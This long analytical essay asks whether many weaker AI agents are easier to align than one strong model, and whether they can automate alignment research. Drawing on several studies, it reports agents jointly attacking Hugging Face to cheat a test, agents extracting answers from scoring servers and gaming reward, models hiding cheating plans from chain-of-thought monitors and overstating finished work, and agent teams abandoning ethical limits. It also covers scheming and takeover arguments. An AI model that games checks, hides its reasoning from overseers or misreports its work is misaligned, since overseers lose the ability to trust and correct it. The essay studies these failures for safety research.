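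A published reply accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but doubts that it depends on such a large number of AIs. A manager given a million new staff would struggle to find them useful work, and many inventions need physical testing before they can be used. The reply also expects governments to race for human-level AI and build fortified, isolated sites to develop it. AIs at these sites might already have the secure base that Karnofsky's copies would have to acquire. This seems right, and it makes the number of AIs less important without making the danger much smaller, because a few thousand AIs that control the right systems could matter more than 300 million writing software.

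More of the argument fails for AIs below human level. An AI that fails most freelance projects can't be relied on to run a profitable business, let alone design weapons, and millions of copies would tend to fail at the same tasks. Large numbers also make a secret harder to keep. If each of 700 agents independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a plan away, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with 10,000 agents it is over 99.9%.

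Weaker AIs can still cooperate against their developers' wishes. At the height of the Hugging Face attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of them quickly joined in, even though they realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. The agents were trying to cheat on a test rather than overthrow anyone, and they could not hold out once people intervened. Four years after Karnofsky asked his readers to imagine AIs coordinating like this, agents well short of broadly superhuman AI had done it on a small scale, and left behind thousands of messages for people to study.

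## Whether weaker AIs are easier to align for the same output

Finnveden's *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) claims that, for a given amount of useful work, many weaker AIs will be easier to align than one strong AI. It lists reasoning written in readable text as a safety advantage of weaker AIs. Much of what investigators know about the attack on Hugging Face comes from reasoning that the agents wrote down, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*.

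### Steps a person can follow

Suppose a bank wants to know why its payment system slows down every Friday. One very capable AI might give the right answer almost at once, without writing out its reasoning. A hundred weaker agents would have to send each other their findings in writing, and an engineer could read those messages and object to any step that looked wrong or dangerous.

Finnveden argues that an AI that thinks less well than a human expert will rarely make a leap that a human couldn't have made. If a group of such AIs makes a good suggestion, people should usually be able to break it down into reasons they understand, because he doubts the AIs could have generated it otherwise.

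One possible answer is that agents can find solutions by trial and error. They can try 10,000 settings for a piece of software and keep the fastest, without any person or AI knowing why it is fastest. Finnveden expects weaker AIs to do some of their work this way. His argument is therefore stronger for agents that choose by reasoning than for those that choose by testing.

He also points out that developers could ruin the advantage by training a whole group of agents together on the group's results. The agents might start exchanging lists of numbers instead of words, or hide meanings in ordinary English. He gives some reasons to hope this won't happen quickly. A large group is expensive to run, so developers can't afford to train it this way for long. They might do nearly as well by training each agent separately and keeping the messages readable. Even garbled English should be easier to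 interpret than the numbers inside a neural network.

Uneven ability is another problem. Where AI is far ahead of people, they may not understand its steps even if it writes them all down. Software could check Claude's surprising steps in the Riemann proof, but it can't check surprising advice about foreign policy.

### One software change under two kinds of feedback

Developers can train an AI by rewarding good results (outcome-based feedback) or good ways of working (process-based feedback). Ought, which built the AI research assistant Elicit, credits the ideas behind this distinction mainly to Paul Christiano and the researcher Jon Uesato. In Finnveden's version of process-based feedback, the AI only recommends actions, and people score each recommendation by thinking about it carefully, without first trying it out.

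Suppose a hundred agents propose a change that makes an online shop's payment page load twice as fast. They rewrite 600 lines of code and attach their reasons for each part.

Under outcome-based feedback, the developer installs the change on a test copy of the shop, runs 2,000 automatic tests and times the page. If the page passes, training reinforces whatever the agents did. At $1 of computing per proposal, 10,000 rounds of feedback cost $10,000. But suppose the page is faster because one agent removed a check for stolen cards that none of the tests covers. Training then rewards that agent for removing the check and the other 99 for not objecting. An agent that gave a misleading reason for the removal would earn the same reward.

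Under process-based feedback, an engineer reads the code and the reasons, perhaps with an AI's advice, and scores the proposal without running it. The engineer would probably notice the missing check and give a low score. If each review takes three hours at $80 an hour, ten thousand rounds would cost $2.4 million and take one engineer about 15 years. The engineer would also approve some faulty changes that a test would have caught in seconds. Finnveden calls this a serious downside.

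He thinks groups of weaker AIs could still compete under this kind of training, because the agents already know how to program and the feedback only has to steer them. If 500 rounds were enough, the feedback would cost $120,000. Only the proposals used for training need such careful reading, so spread over 100,000 later changes, the cost would be $1.20 each. The developer could also test those later changes before customers used them, as long as the results didn't go back into training.

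In return, the agents gain nothing from effects on the world that the engineer can't foresee. But they can still gain by making a proposal look good, and Finnveden accepts that this kind of feedback doesn't guarantee safe goals.

*MONA* (2025) turns the idea into a training method. The agent learns from the immediate reward for each step and from an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. It earns no extra reward for a multi-step plan that the overseer can't follow. The agent can still cheat within a single step, but *MONA* describes this as easier to deal with.

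Feedback on each step can also produce better results than feedback on the final answer alone. Lightman and colleagues found this in mathematics in 2023, as *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) recounts. Step-by-step feedback should matter even more in long projects. If a hundred agents take 200 steps each, a single score at the end gives very little information about any one of the 20,000 steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes this as a central technical problem in training agents for long tasks.

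Developers therefore have a commercial reason to judge the process. But they often train another AI to score the steps because engineers are too expensive. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that these AI judges can be biased and that the model in training can learn to exploit them, whereas a reliable test of the final answer is hard to cheat. Automated scoring saves most of the engineer's $240 but loses some of the safety that the engineer's review was meant to provide.

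### What written reasoning leaves out

A reasoning model's written steps are called its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) described reading this text as a promising but fragile way to catch a model that intends to misbehave. The text is "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer, and "monitorable" if a reader can use it to detect bad behaviour. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) notes that a chain of thought can be monitorable without being faithful.

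In April 2025, Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). This test may be too strict. Exame also reports that Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

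The evidence is mixed on whether training on results makes written reasoning less faithful. If a model has to write out its steps to get the right answer, such training should keep those steps useful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned the cues that influenced them much more often than other models did. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often the written steps were necessary for the answer. For two DeepSeek R1 models, the figure was over 90% in mathematics but 40% or less when they judged the sentiment of a text. For most general-purpose models, it was below 18%. But *RFEval* (2026) found that training by reward can make reasoning less faithful, and that a right answer does not guarantee faithful reasoning.

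The damage is clearest when the reward contradicts the stated task. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, told models to stay under a word limit but rewarded them for exceeding it. The models sometimes wrote three times the limit, while their chains of thought mainly discussed how to stay within it. Another task rewarded code that passed some tests and failed others. Across three tasks and three models, the models cheated 87% of the time, and an AI that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating outputs.

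Writing too many words takes no planning, so models might reveal more in their chains of thought when cheating is difficult. Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had an AI infer from the training records what the reward actually favoured, and added its description to the model's instructions. The model then often mentioned the real reward in its chains of thought, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

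Developers can do similar damage by penalising a model's reasoning. When OpenAI penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, the model learned to hide its plans and kept cheating, according to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*.

More capable models may leave people less written reasoning to read. In January 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* argued that standard AI systems can't reason at length without writing their reasoning out. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later that year, sends information through some of its layers more than once before it writes each token. Understanding AI reports that Astra can often solve fairly easy problems without any chain of thought, and writes a shorter one for hard problems. An OpenAI executive replied that the amount of sequential computation behind each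 token is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Astra can also change how it words its reasoning when asked. It did so in 60.9% of OpenAI's tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. A model with this ability could more easily keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. A study described in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* found that training on checkable results cut this ability more than tenfold, but OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found in November that training by reward can increase it.

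OpenAI now expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. One reason is that models that are better at predicting text can do more work without writing out their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI monitorable have weakened in the institute's own tests. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent link between ability and monitorability in experiments on small models.

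Most of this supports Finnveden's comparison, because a weaker model usually has to write down more of its work. But developers keep replacing weaker models with stronger ones, and keeping the weaker ones can be a disadvantage, as it was for the coding teams with weaker subagents.

### Eight sensible parts and an unsafe whole

Reading the agents' messages helps only if the problem appears in them. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on ten consulting projects and two software projects, all of which set business goals against ethics. On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the consulting projects, single agents running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher than teams on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. Excluding every refusal to do the work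 reduced the gap to 2.27 points. Agents that worked on narrow parts of a project lost sight of its ethical limits. When one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause and a way to fix it. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases for an average of at most $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

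Sometimes one agent did the whole job. In the basic team, a manager agent divided it among eight coder agents that couldn't message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis cases than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 points for Opus 4.1.

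More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Developers therefore can't predict how a team will behave on one task by testing the model alone or testing a team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI read the agents' records to find out what went wrong. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished sepsis program on real data, so they found its fatal errors less often. They were also less likely to try to fix the errors they found. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents in a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, but they explained the news results less well. An engineer who read each coder's work might have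 found eight sensible pieces of software and no sign of danger, because the mistake was that no agent ran a necessary test.

Srinivasan and colleagues found several obvious remedies unreliable. These were having agents review each other's work, giving the reviewers instructions about safety, adding a group chat, and telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety. The best solution was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. This brought teams to within a few points of single agents, or above them, in nearly every case.

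These experiments used only Claude models and goals designed to conflict. In both studies, the team and the single agent ran on the same model, so neither study directly compares many weak AIs with one strong AI. But weaker agents would probably need to divide the work into even smaller pieces, which would make it easier for each agent to ignore the whole.

### When each agent has a different user

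Agents that share a calendar or budget often work for people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this in 77 scenarios with up to five models. It compared a single agent that served everyone (a coordinator) with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could message each other. The table gives some results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

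| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar, with the facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

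When teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic test, Opus 5 teams often failed to use information they had. When the facts about an urgent patient came in over several calls and the team failed to book the patient in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the test in 80% of cases.

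Paliskara and colleagues found simple fixes, but each setting needed a different one. A lead agent that put the most valuable jobs first helped teams share a computing budget. For group bookings, letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference, seemingly because agents were paying before they had read their messages. When the researchers reran failed bookings and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without this block. In the clinic, better instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3% across all scenarios, well above the coordinator's 84.3%. Teams can therefore outperform a single agent, but someone first has to find out what each kind of team does badly.

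Copies that reason alike can also coordinate poorly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine Gemini agents completed about five of eight jobs on average, because the agents tended to make the same choice. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number in its instructions, but giving all nine the same number made little difference. Someone who read only one agent's reasoning could find its choice reasonable.

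### More text than people can read

Finnveden estimates that a typical person reads about five words per second. His example of 23 million tokens per second is about 17 million words per second, so about 3.5 million people would have to read at once to keep up. Covering the whole day in eight-hour shifts would take more than ten million people. No one could follow every step, though a person may be able to follow any given one.

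Real AI projects already produce too much text for a person to read in full. One person would need about 2,700 working years to read what the Navier–Stokes agents wrote in less than four days.

People could read a sample instead. Suppose a hundred agents took 20,000 steps, and an engineer reads a random 1% of them. If a dangerous plan appears openly in 50 of the 20,000 steps, the engineer has about a 40% chance of seeing it. If it appears in only one, the chance is 1%. A sample also can't include a step that was never taken, such as the test that many of the sepsis teams skipped.

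An AI can read all of another AI's output, but reading more doesn't always help it catch violations. Exame reports that in a simulated security exercise by the AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the model's actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI hasn't explained why or disclosed how many cases the comparison covered, and reading the reasoning helped in other researchers' tests. Two models from the same family may share blind spots, and a plausible excuse in the reasoning might fool an AI as it would a person.

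A crowd of weaker AIs is probably easier to investigate than one strong AI that produces the same output, but it isn't clearly easier to keep safe. Investigators can search a huge record once they know what went wrong, but to prevent harm, somebody has to notice the problem in time and have the authority to stop the work. The agents' attack on Hugging Face went ahead even though they discussed what they were doing in messages that people could read.

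## Whether weaker AIs can do alignment research

Alignment researchers have far more ideas for stopping agents from behaving as they did in the attack on Hugging Face than they have time to test. Testing those ideas is an obvious use for cheap AI labour.

### Just good enough to help

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed that people should build an AI just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research, and check its work, rather than try to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. The results would help them align a more capable AI, which would help align the next one. Leike called the first AI in this chain a minimum viable product (MVP), a term borrowed from business.

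The plan assumes that judging research is easier than producing it. A researcher who would never have thought of an idea may still recognise it as a good one, so an AI could be useful even if 99 out of every 100 of its ideas were bad. But people need time to read the ideas, so if there were a very large number, AI would have to do much of the checking too.

Leike thought an AI doing alignment research needn't be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things at once. He thought it also wouldn't need internet access or the ability to act in the world.

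The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sets a higher bar for an alignment MVP, which must safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Such an AI would be specialised rather than mediocre, and earlier AIs could do only part of the work. Carlsmith argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence directly, so anyone who thinks people could build the superintelligence without AI help should expect them to manage the MVP too. He also allows for people to keep reading the AI's research and intervene when something looks wrong.

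### Scores, experiments and arguments

How much alignment research people can hand over to AIs depends on how they can tell good research from bad. Carlsmith calls the kind that is easiest to evaluate "number go up" research. For example, a researcher might try to make a model flatter its users less often, and a test can measure whether the rate fell.

Much alignment research resembles biology or physics, and Carlsmith calls it normal science. In one of his examples, researchers trained language models to write insecure computer code and found that the models became misaligned more broadly. Other researchers can't settle what this means with a single number, but they can repeat the experiment, change the code and test competing explanations. Carlsmith also counts mathematics as normal science, because mathematicians can reliably check proofs.

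Conceptual research deals with questions that neither experiment nor proof can settle by the time people need the answer, such as which dangers to prepare for and whether the evidence is good enough to release a model. Carlsmith defines it by how people evaluate it rather than by how much original thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions. Where people have only argument to go on, as in philosophy and much of politics, they often disagree for generations.

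*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* compares the problem to the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano about takeoff. AIs will make reasonable points, but their listeners will have no idea whether the points are correct. The paper proposes training AIs to improve their own beliefs as well as the best human researchers can, and to report their findings just as accurately.

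Carlsmith hopes that AI can do an enormous amount of experimental research first, and that some of it will improve how people check conceptual work. Experiments could help measure how well people can tell whom to believe. Agents could run debates in which one AI argues for the right answer and another for a wrong one, then measure how often a judge who doesn't know the answer picks correctly. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which kinds of AI assistance help readers find them. Physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce recent results in it with help from AIs that have never seen those results.

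### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026 Anthropic tested AI agents on a research problem with a single clear score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had the agents study how a weak supervisor can train a stronger AI, as people may one day have to do with broadly superhuman AI. A language model with half a billion parameters represented the human supervisors, and one with four billion the stronger AI. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, was one of the researchers.

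In the main task, a model compared two chatbot replies and chose the better one. The weak teacher labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the student learned from those labels. The score was the share of the gap between teacher and student that the training recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

The best possible accuracy is the student's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time. If the student reaches 65% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered a quarter of the gap and scores 0.25.

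Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Each had its own workspace, but all could read one another's findings and code. The correct answers were on a separate server, which returned only a score.

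This comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of what the agents did, and these two were tuning known methods rather than inventing new ones. But at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid researchers in a later experiment, 800 hours of human work would cost $120,000, excluding computing time.

One of the agents' methods estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right, based on the teacher's confidence in the label and the student's prediction before any training. The student then trains on the corrected labels, and the method repeats the estimate with the improved student. This method scored 0.78.

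Extra agents helped more when they started with different ideas. Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), explains that each agent received a vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight the training gave to different examples. With these suggestions, the agents scored over four times as much as the humans. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under three times as much. Agents did worse when they had to follow a detailed, fixed workflow. Those without one ran tests that needed little compute before committing to training that needed much more.

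The best method also worked on two tasks the agents had not used to develop it, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at programming.

Wen and colleagues then tried the unreliable-witness method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The result improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but the full report says it was the one that had scored 0.78, so we don't know how the 0.97 method would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked Sonnet for its first guesses in too crude a way, which left the method little to use in correcting the labels. They may be right, but the method still didn't work on a model Anthropic had released, and developers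 need methods that work on such models.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. In the programming task, the student was supposed to judge whether code worked, but agents ran the code instead. Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic caught and disqualified the cheating entries.

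Anthropic suggests that generating many ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", the ability to tell in advance which ideas will work. This applies Finnveden's bet on quantity to alignment. But the company deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, and it notes that most alignment problems are much less tidy.

### Ten measured failures

Anthropic's next experiment, in August, was closer to everyday alignment work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten kinds of misbehaviour that have public tests, including lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistakes, revealing private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

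Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, starting from a shared survey of earlier research. Each agent proposed a way to train a small model with two to seven billion parameters, carried it out in about 30 minutes on one chip, and saw the score before trying again. Before each attempt, it had to write a short paper describing the method, so that it couldn't invent a justification after seeing the result.

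On each test, the score was the share of the distance to perfection that the training covered. If a model was honest in 60% of cases before training and 80% after, the method had covered half the distance. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests by taking the geometric mean. A method that covered 64% of the distance on one test and 25% on another would score

√(0.64 × 0.25) = 0.4.

A method that made no progress on even one test would score zero overall, which stopped agents from putting all their effort into the easiest test. Chen and colleagues also excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

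For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and in nearly every case they held up in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single test, the improvement didn't generalise, so part of the success was due to the people who chose several different tests for each failure.

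For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chip used to train the model.

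The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each person submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents received a score after every attempt and could revise. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact, though a second attempt might have fixed that. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours to outperform the people.

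The agents' result was also the best of about 150, so some of it is luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each measured score was typically off by three points in either direction, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues take the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the promising ones. They don't treat it as a fair comparison.

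Human guidance made little difference to the search. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although different starting points had helped in April. This may be because the survey of earlier research gave every agent in August a wide choice of ideas from the start.

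A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by luck. Other agents built training data that imitated the tests, or hid a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their code. Only one cheating entry reached the top three for the failure it addressed. But Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the code and made the final decision on each suspected case, so it was judging copies of itself and may have shared their blind spots, and the 2.4% is best read as a minimum.

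One part of the study closely resembled Leike's plan, in which a weaker AI helps align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained only 2,400 examples and raised the model's score to 65% on an audit of all ten failures. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released scored 72%.

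That is impressive for so little data, but it was an easy version of the task. Sonnet 5 was almost as capable as its student, scoring 156 to the student's 158 on Epoch AI's index of AI ability. The student had already had some alignment training. Sonnet was also optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%, while a developer also has to worry about failures that nobody has thought to audit.

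### When there is no score to trust

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) consider that harder situation. They set aside deliberate sabotage by the AIs and argue that even agents with no hidden agenda could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe.

The argument starts from a decision that alignment research has to support, which is whether to release a new model. The developer must first estimate how likely the model is to be scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Nobody can measure this directly without giving the model a chance to do serious harm and seeing whether it does. Researchers instead use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and studies of the model's internal workings, and have to judge how much it reveals. There are no clear criteria for this judgement, and experts can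 be wrong about such things for a long time. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

The next premise is that the mistakes left after training tend to be ones people don't notice, because developers train AIs to produce work that people approve of. Suppose an AI's research contains 100 statistical errors and 100 bad assumptions, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors but only 10% of the assumptions. If training removes everything they catch, 10 errors and 90 bad assumptions are left. The research now has half as many mistakes, but 90% of them are the kind reviewers usually miss.

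Reviewers may also not think to look for some of an AI's mistakes, because a human researcher would be unlikely to make them. In one of Bowkis and colleagues' examples, an agent designs a test for scheming and stores it in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model being tested can see the name.

Current AIs misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes the same behavior in ordinary use. AIs oversell what they have done and leave out problems, mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program can't easily check, which include a lot of alignment research.

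Even a collection of sound studies can add up to a false conclusion if the studies share an assumption. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming, and asks agents for ten studies. A harmless model passes every study, while a scheming one passes each with probability one-half. If the studies are independent, a scheming model passes all ten about once in a thousand times. After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is

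(0.2 × 1/1,024) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.02%,

or about one in 4,000.

Now suppose all ten studies assume that a scheming model would give itself away in its written reasoning, and there is a 10% chance that this is false. If it is false, a scheming model passes everything. Its chance of passing all ten studies is therefore no longer one in a thousand but

0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 ≈ 10%.

After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is now about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than the developer thinks. A million more studies with the same assumption could never bring that chance below 2.4%, but one study that didn't depend on the assumption would cut it in half. AI makes it easy to produce the million studies, but copies of one model may be poor at thinking of a study that doesn't depend on the assumption.

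Finally, Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers have no safe way to learn from their mistakes. Physicists can abandon a wrong theory when an experiment eventually contradicts it, but if a developer wrongly decides that a very powerful model is safe, the model may do irreversible damage before anybody finds the error.

There are two main ideas for training agents to make these judgements well. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. But people would need some way to check the harder tasks to know whether it had. The other is to split a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having AIs debate it point by point. Somebody must then combine the answers, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods can't yet do this when the answers are uncertain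 and depend on one another.

The argument that this could happen is convincing, but it doesn't include an estimate of the likelihood. Human researchers also share assumptions and overlook mistakes, so a fair comparison would need error rates for both humans and AIs, which nobody has.

The premise about mistaken verdicts is also weaker in the early phase than it will be later. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were too weak to prevent people from stopping them and studying their messages. While models remain at that level, developers can make predictions about safety, find out which were wrong and try again. Bowkis and colleagues themselves suggest testing agents on finished research projects whose results the agents haven't seen. Such practice would help much less if stronger models failed in entirely new ways, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that methods that work on today's models may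 stop working beyond human level.

### Smart enough to help, smart enough to rebel

A more basic objection to Leike's plan is that any AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to use. *We won’t get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb* (Rogero, 2025) raises this objection to a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt in which trustworthy AIs outperform top human experts in AI research, safety research and philosophy.

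Rogero thinks that AIs capable of solving alignment, running fast and in large numbers, might be able to take over the world. He also expects them to understand themselves. People's instructions conflict, and a clever AI would notice, when resolving these conflicts, where its own goals differed from its developer's. AIs smart enough to solve alignment would then be, in his words, "smart enough to wonder why they should". He doubts that anything less capable could make meaningful progress. He adds that if developers already knew how to give a powerful AI the right goals, they wouldn't need its help with alignment.

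Greenblatt accepted much of this in the comments. He agreed that such AIs would be a serious threat, and that they could probably take over if people used them widely for several years without strong precautions. But in his view, the first task is only to align AIs somewhat more capable than top human experts; he wasn't proposing that people use an untrustworthy AI to align a vastly smarter one. The AIs aligned first would need to "robustly pursue the intended aims in practice" while doing safety research, but wouldn't have to share every human value. Weaker AIs would add labour to this first task, and the newly aligned AIs could then work on aligning their successors. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* similarly recommends handing safety work to AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires.

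Rogero disagrees. Nobody knows how to build specific goals into any AI, weak or strong, so he thinks Greenblatt's first task already requires most of the missing knowledge. He argues that anyone who understood a weak AI well enough to align it completely could probably do the same for a superintelligence. They disagree partly because they use "align" differently. Rogero meant an AI that would still steer entirely towards human values after thinking them over, while Greenblatt meant something much more modest.

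Another reader, Simon Lermen, expects that alignment will need breakthroughs that no amount of human-level AI labour can supply. Lermen compared alignment to an excavation. Enough people with shovels can finish the job if the ground is all sand, but there may be bedrock underneath that shovels can't break.

Rogero's claim that weaker AIs can't make meaningful progress now looks too strong, since in the 2026 experiments, agents incapable of taking over the world found ways to make small models lie and flatter less. He could fairly reply that this progress was minor, because the agents reduced behaviour that people already knew how to measure and didn't discover how to give an AI a chosen goal. Greenblatt's first task is also far from finished. Redwood Research reports that current AIs oversell their work when it is hard to check, which would fail even his modest standard.

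Weaker AIs can help with alignment research, but nobody has shown that they can help enough. Whether they can depends on how much of the problem can be split into pieces small enough for them to solve.

### Where numbers have helped so far

Agents have sped up the search for training methods when people give them a good score to improve. It is less certain how much of the speedup comes from having many agents, because neither Anthropic experiment compared a team with a single agent on the same budget. The closest test was in the August work on flattery, where Chen and colleagues stopped the five agents from reading one another's results. The best method then covered 17.1% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 23.3% when the agents could read them. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance.

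There is much less evidence about research that resembles normal science. Besides running experiments, such research involves explaining puzzling results and choosing which question to study next, and neither study asked agents to do these things. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined how people and agents create new tests for AI, and found that people still played a pivotal role in coming up with the ideas. This is consistent with the finding that human ideas didn't help in August, because the August agents already had their tests and needed only a method.

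*Aligning Autoresearch* also introduced HackBench, which measures whether agents can locate the cheating in a piece of research. Current agents aren't good enough at this, which is a problem for the whole plan because people will need other AIs to help find the cheating.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, argues that designing a test counts as conceptual research, even though researchers usually do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part. Progress in conceptual research is hard to verify, so agents have no obvious target to optimise. Cotton-Barratt thinks automated experiments may arrive well before automated conceptual work, which would make people who can specify good measurements more valuable.

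Some failures would be slow to study even with a perfect test. If each attempt takes 30 minutes, one chip can run tests of 48 training methods in a day. If a failure appears only after an agent has worked for three days, the same chip can run only about ten tests in a month. More chips wouldn't shorten the wait for each result. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could fall behind for this reason, since developers often get quicker feedback on whether a model has become more capable.

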